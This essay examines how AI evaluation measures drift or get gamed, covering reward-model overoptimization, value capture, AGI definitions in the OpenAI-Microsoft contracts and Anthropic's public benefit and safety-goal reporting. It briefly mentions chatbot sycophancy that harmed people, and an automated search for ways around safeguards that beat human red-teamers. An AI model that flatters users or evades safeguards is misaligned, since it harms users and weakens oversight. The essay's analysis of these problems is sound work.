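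When they picked the best of many answers, the gold score roughly followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is how useful the small model's scores are to begin with, and β is how quickly that usefulness declines as *d* grows. The formula peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 2 and β = 0.1, the gold score rises to 10 at *d* = 10 and falls back to zero at *d* = 20.

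A company's early gains on a measure can therefore be real, and an evaluator who dismisses them all will be wrong about as often as one who believes them all. She needs a second measure that the company isn't trying to raise. If both rise, pupils are probably learning, but if only the rewarded one rises, the company has passed the point where raising it helps pupils learn.

### When the measure replaces the value

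The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different failure, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich values enters a setting that offers simpler versions of them, usually numbers, and starts using the simpler versions to make decisions. In one of his examples, a person buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up pursuing a higher step count instead.

Nguyen also draws on sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on American law schools. Applicants used to compare schools with different missions, and had to work out what they wanted from a legal career. After a magazine began ranking the schools, many applicants assumed that the best school was the highest-ranked one that would admit them.

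Under Goodhart's law, people may still care about the original benefit and complain when the measure stops tracking it. Under value capture, they don't complain, because they have come to care about the measure instead. An evaluator who asks whether they are satisfied with it will therefore miss the problem. She should instead ask the tutoring company's staff to describe a change that would raise the score but make the chatbot worse. If nobody can, either the measure is perfect or the staff have forgotten what benefit it was meant to track.

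Simple measures also have benefits that Nguyen's account could lead people to undervalue. A ranking helps a law school applicant whose family knows no lawyers, and a common test lets schools in different towns compare chatbots without long discussions about what education is. The danger comes from using these measures to settle questions they were not designed to answer.

### Retesting construct validity

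A measure's scores can improve while its construct validity, or how well it measures what it is meant to measure, declines. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that no single comparison can establish construct validity when the quality being measured can't be observed directly, as with anxiety. Researchers have to predict how a good measure would behave and check several of those predictions.

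For the mathematics test, an evaluator could predict that scores will rise after good teaching, agree fairly well with teachers' judgements, and barely change after a lesson on filling in the answer sheet. To check whether the test is still valid, she could give a random sample of pupils a longer oral examination each year and keep its questions secret from the companies. Suppose that in the first year, pupils who score ten points higher on the test score seven points higher in the oral examination, but by the third year that difference has shrunk to two. The test has then lost most of its validity, even if the average score has risen every year.

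Many AI benchmarks would have trouble passing a check like this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

A measure can also become less valid when no one is gaming it. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, wrote in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that models have already overtaken the expert graders of some benchmarks, and that some evaluations give models only a fraction of the computing power they have in real use. A grader who can't follow an answer may reward confidence or good layout, which the evaluator will record as ability. A measure therefore needs retesting whenever the systems become much more capable, as well as when someone has a motive to cheat.

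### What counted as AGI

The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the clearest case of a measure that changed along with the interests of the people using it. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The Charter doesn't list that work or specify a test, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI.

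That judgement began to have financial consequences when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI stated on its website that the commercial terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology". OpenAI's board could therefore, in principle, cut its largest investor off from its best systems by declaring AGI.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a different definition in 2023, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies have not published the contract, so its exact wording is uncertain.

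OpenAI and Microsoft replaced those terms on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. It also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies revised the deal again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap.

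| Terms | Who decides | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter definition, used from 2019 | OpenAI's board | Power to end Microsoft's access to its best systems | Access until then |
| Profit threshold, reported for 2023 | OpenAI's board, bound by a sum of money | Billions in investment | Access that would probably last for years, since OpenAI was losing money |
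| October 2025 | Independent panel | Microsoft's agreement to the restructuring, and a way to end the revenue share | Rights to models until 2032 with or without AGI, and freedom to pursue AGI itself |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the revenue share is concerned | A cap on its payments, and freedom to sell through any cloud company | Payments until 2030 with or without AGI, and no more revenue share to pay to OpenAI |

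The profit threshold has poor construct validity as a measure of general intelligence. A system that could do every job might not qualify if OpenAI gave it away, while a system that was merely popular might qualify with enough advertising revenue. But a contract needs terms that an accountant can check, and the meaning of "most economically valuable work" could have been disputed for years. Microsoft and OpenAI were entitled to define a word in their own contract as they liked.

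The harm was to everyone else. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the public definition of AGI in its Charter never changed. Anyone tracking that definition would have seen a stable measure, while a private definition determined who got the technology. When a public promise depends on a defined term, an investigator should look for every contract that defines the same term and ask the company which definition it is using.

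Executives' public remarks about AGI need the same scrutiny. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that declaring one's own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His preferred test was world economic growth of 10% a year. He was right that OpenAI should not judge for itself whether it has reached AGI. But his test would also have kept Microsoft's licence in force for a very long time, because the world economy has never grown nearly that fast.

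The October 2025 panel was the best of these arrangements, since neither company could decide the question alone. But the companies did not announce its members or the test they would apply, so they would have argued over the choice of experts instead of the definition. Removing AGI from the revenue terms in 2026 solved more of the problem, because both companies have less reason to stretch the word's definition when less money depends on it.

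### Weights chosen after the results

A composite score can mislead even when every part of it is accurate. In an invented example, chatbot A scores 80 for usefulness and 50 for safety, while chatbot B scores 60 for usefulness and 75 for safety.

| Weights | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness 0.5, safety 0.5 | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 75 = **67.5** |
| Usefulness 0.7, safety 0.3 | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = **71** | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 75 = 64.5 |

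The two chatbots tie when usefulness carries about 56% of the weight. The maker of A can win by raising that weight from 50% to just above 56%, and could easily find a respectable reason for such a small change. A minimum standard is harder to get around. If every chatbot must score at least 60 for safety, A fails under any weights.

Arguments about a developer's whole record have the same weakness. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things he held against Anthropic, including its enormous deals for computing power and the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Dario Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, among them strong biological safeguards and support for a California safety law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei argued that these measures "far outweigh" Calvin's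 list. Amodei accepted that the company had handled some of Calvin's examples badly, so the two disagreed less about the facts than about how much each should count, and neither had set those weights before knowing what was on the lists.

### Joining an old series to a new one

Changing how an index is calculated can make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose an index of pupils' learning is 100 in its first year. In the second year, the old method gives 90 and a new method gives 110. If the education ministry publishes 100 and then 110, it will report a 10% improvement, although the only method it used in both years shows a 10% decline.

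The new method might still be better, and might even agree with the old one about the direction of change. Readers can't tell whether the two agree, because the published figures don't include the new method's result for the first year. If that result would have been 125, then 110 is a fall of 12%, but if it would have been 105, then 110 is a rise of nearly 5%.

The ministry should therefore publish both results for at least one overlapping year. It can then link the series by dividing 110 by 90, which gives 1.22, and multiplying the old figures by that ratio. The first year becomes about 122, the second is 110, and the 10% fall still shows. From the third year the ministry can use the new method alone. Linking assumes that the two methods' results would have moved roughly together in the past, so the ministry should mark the join on every chart.

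The same care is needed when a developer rewords a threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes how the company changed its thresholds since the previous report, including the one for new biological and chemical weapons. That threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic judged that its models may significantly help the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

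Earlier in the year, Anthropic (2026) had worded the threshold differently in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. There it described the threshold as the point where models "could significantly help threat actors" to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes, and promised to extend its protections to more uses of its models once they reached that point. Under that wording, the models may already have been at or near the threshold. Anthropic disclosed both the change and the judgement about significant help, so a careful reader can connect the two. But a reader who learned only that the models were below the threshold would not know that it had changed.

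### Protective steps and what they cost

| Step | What it guards against | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the definition and date every version | Unannounced changes | People keep using a flawed definition until the next revision |
| Set the weights before seeing results | Weights that favour one product | The evaluator may have to publish a ranking that looks wrong |
| Use several measures | Gains on one measure that hide losses on another | More work, and each developer can advertise its best score |
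| Hide or rotate the test questions | Training for the test | Outsiders can't inspect the questions, and new ones may be harder or easier |
| Secure funding that the measured party can't withdraw | Evaluators who soften bad findings | A poor evaluator is harder to replace |
| State the grounds for revision in advance | Revisions made because the results were bad | Slower repairs |

The standard solution to the drawback of rotating questions is to keep some of them, say 20 of 100, the same from one year to the next as anchors. If pupils do as well as before on the anchors but worse on the new questions, the new questions are probably harder, and evaluators can adjust the scores. This works only if the anchors stay secret from everyone with a stake in the result, including whoever paid for the test.

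Developers have the least reason to take the funding step. A company could pay an independent body several years' money in advance and let that body choose the evaluator. Anthropic's public benefit fund would be a poor model for this because Anthropic made even the initial shares subject to stockholder approval and left additions up to its board. An evaluator who relied on such money would have to keep the company's directors happy.

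Evaluators need access to data as much as they need money. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It has also set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for publishing a policy proposal on how governments could support such evaluators, including who should fund them and how to protect their independence. A key detail will be whether a developer could remove an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

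Good reasons to revise a measure include an error in the method, a leaked test, or evidence that the measure no longer predicts the benefit. A bad result or a competitor's better score is not a good reason. A company will sometimes have both a good reason and a bad result in the same year. If the old figures remain available, people can judge the reason without guessing at the motive.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

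Delaware law lets Anthropic's board choose the standards for reporting on the company's public benefit. In the foreword to the company's first annual report, Daniela Amodei wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". She promised a definition of success and proof of progress towards it.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides success into five pillars. Each describes a future the company is working towards, so the heading "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" is a goal, not a claim that they have been solved. The table shows each pillar's short definition alongside the company's Roadmap, its published measurements and METR's reviews of its risk reports. "None" marks an entry that none of these sources supplies.

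| Pillar | Baseline | Dated target | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved | First figures for three measures of AI development | Goals on security, monitoring and misuse, due in January and July 2027 | METR's reviews, with embedded evaluators planned |
| 2. AI safety is a universal practice backed by law | None | Two policy papers, due in December 2026 and January 2027 | None specified, though anyone can see which laws pass |
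| 3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability | None | None | None |
| 4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | None | None | None |
| 5. Everyone shares AI's benefits | None | None | None |

The Roadmap is about safety, so it helps most with the first two pillars, though it matches even those only loosely. The three measures are the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are useful, but none of them tracks whether the technical problems are getting closer to a solution. Anthropic can also meet both policy targets by publishing documents, even if no legislature adopts them. For the second target, it may instead publish an explanation of why it decided against a proposal.

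The definitions improve on the company's charter in one respect, by specifying who should benefit. The charter's phrase "the long-term benefit of humanity" leaves that open. Under the fourth pillar, prosperity should empower "every person to pursue a good life", and under the fifth, benefits should reach people everywhere. Anthropic would find it hard to claim success on those terms if most people became richer but a large minority lost their livelihoods.

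The pillars can also conflict, and the list doesn't rank them. The third is that democracies should hold the lead in AI, which is a reason to move quickly. The first is that developers must avoid severe and irreversible harm, which may be a reason to slow down. The company could therefore cite the third in a year when it releases a model early and the first in a year when it holds one back.

Daniela Amodei's examples of progress in the foreword vary in quality. The best one includes a comparison: the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, where it used to take up to a day. The time saved is real, but it is still a proxy for a better response to the disease. She also credits Claude with finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The number of flaws since repaired would be closer to a benefit,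 because a flaw that stays open after its discovery may be more dangerous than before. A survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries records what people who use the product hope for, but not what happened to people who gave it up or never had it.

Anthropic selected all these cases, and they are all favourable. The pages would be more convincing if it had promised in advance to publish a particular figure for each pillar every year, whichever way it moved. For the fifth pillar, that could be the share of Claude's users who live in low-income countries. For the fourth, it might come from a yearly survey of workers in the occupations where businesses use Claude most.

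The report closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its members hold no equity, according to Anthropic (2026), which makes them better placed to criticise than an executive. But the commentary is not an audit, and TNW noted that the Trust had not used its power to demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. Sarah Kreps of Cornell raised a more basic doubt, telling the Associated Press that people immersed in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe they are working for humanity and still not know how to measure the public benefit.

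### The archive of past safety goals

Anthropic does much better with its safety goals. Its *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the full wording of goals that the company has completed, changed or retired, with the date it set each version, the target date and the reasons for the change. A separate log lists 12 dated updates between April and October 2026, including the correction of a mistyped deadline. The company has also promised to try not to make goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute".

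| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; the company decided not to set a new goal |
| Policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July, by Anthropic's own judgement |
| First phase of an extreme-security prototype | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Measures to uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October without a replacement |
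| Automated search for ways round its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these is close to a model of how to keep a measure stable. In February, Anthropic set the test in advance by stating that its own method should match or exceed the combined efforts of the outsiders who earn rewards for getting past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. In October, it reported that an automated system had beaten the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took a day or two, while the outsiders had weeks or months. Because the February wording is still there, readers can see that the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison Anthropic described covered only biological ones.

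In February Anthropic promised to update the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it "clarified" that the 90 days run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Suppose the company rewrites the constitution in January and deploys the model in June. On the most natural reading of the old wording, it would have to publish the new text by April, but the new wording lets it wait until September. Waiting that long would keep the new promise and break the old one, so the change weakened the promise rather than clarifying it, unless "relevant" had meant deployment all along.

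The retirement of the constitution goal in October is the hardest case. Part of Anthropic's explanation is a good reason to revise the goal. The company had checked samples of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped checking routinely. But it also admitted that it had not tested its arguments about alignment "as extensively as we had intended", which sounds more like a failure to carry out the work than a discovery that the goal was wrong. The Roadmap's alignment section now has no dated goal, only a plan to keep the constitution up to date while the company considers better goals. The first pillar of the Public Benefit Report also depends more on alignment than on any other part of safety.

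The extreme-security goal slipped because, as Anthropic explained ten days before the deadline, the company had moved staff to a broader security effort that it expected to do more good. Anthropic also disclosed that it had given little attention to physical security in the finished prototype, although the plan had included it.

These criticisms are possible only because Anthropic kept the evidence. A developer that overwrote its old goals would look more consistent but deserve less trust, so nobody should score developers by the number of changes in their archives. If journalists did, companies would quickly learn to set vague goals that never need changing.

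### The case against stable measures

Some people would object that a measure shouldn't stay stable, because people disagree about what AI is for and learn more over time. When Anthropic asked nearly 52,000 Americans to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, the most popular, curing disease, appeared in only 48% of answers. Any single measure would therefore leave out what many people want most. And an evaluator who fixed her measure of chatbots in 2022 would probably not have included sycophancy, one of the main ways chatbots later harmed people. Dario Amodei has similarly defended the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as flexibility the company needed.

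The objection is right about what a measure should contain but not about how it should be changed. A school that never revised its mathematics test would eventually be testing skills that no one uses, but the companies that sell to the school should not be able to revise the test on the day the results come out. A procedure for the tutoring chatbot could work as follows.

1. Anyone may propose a change, including the company, and must give a reason.
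2. A panel that no company appoints or pays decides, and publishes its decision before the year's tests begin.
3. Both versions run for a year, and the schools publish both results.
4. The old version stays available, with its dates.
5. Changing the procedure itself takes a larger majority and a year's notice.

Suppose new research finds that pupils who use chatbots late at night sleep badly. The panel could add a question about sleep from the following September, and nobody would have reason to suspect the company of choosing it. If someone leaks the test a week before pupils sit it, the panel should withdraw it at once and record that the year has no comparable figure.

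Whatever the procedure, parents who care most about exam results will want a different chatbot from parents who care most about confidence. Averaging the two results would hide this disagreement, so it is better to publish them separately and let a school decide, in public, which it values more.

The objection to holding a measure fixed is strongest when the measure is new. Researchers who are still working out how to measure dependence on chatbots should be free to change their questions every month, because no contract or licence yet depends on the answers. The procedure should be fixed just before money starts to depend on them. By then the party being measured should no longer control the procedure. Most of the public would probably agree, since only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.
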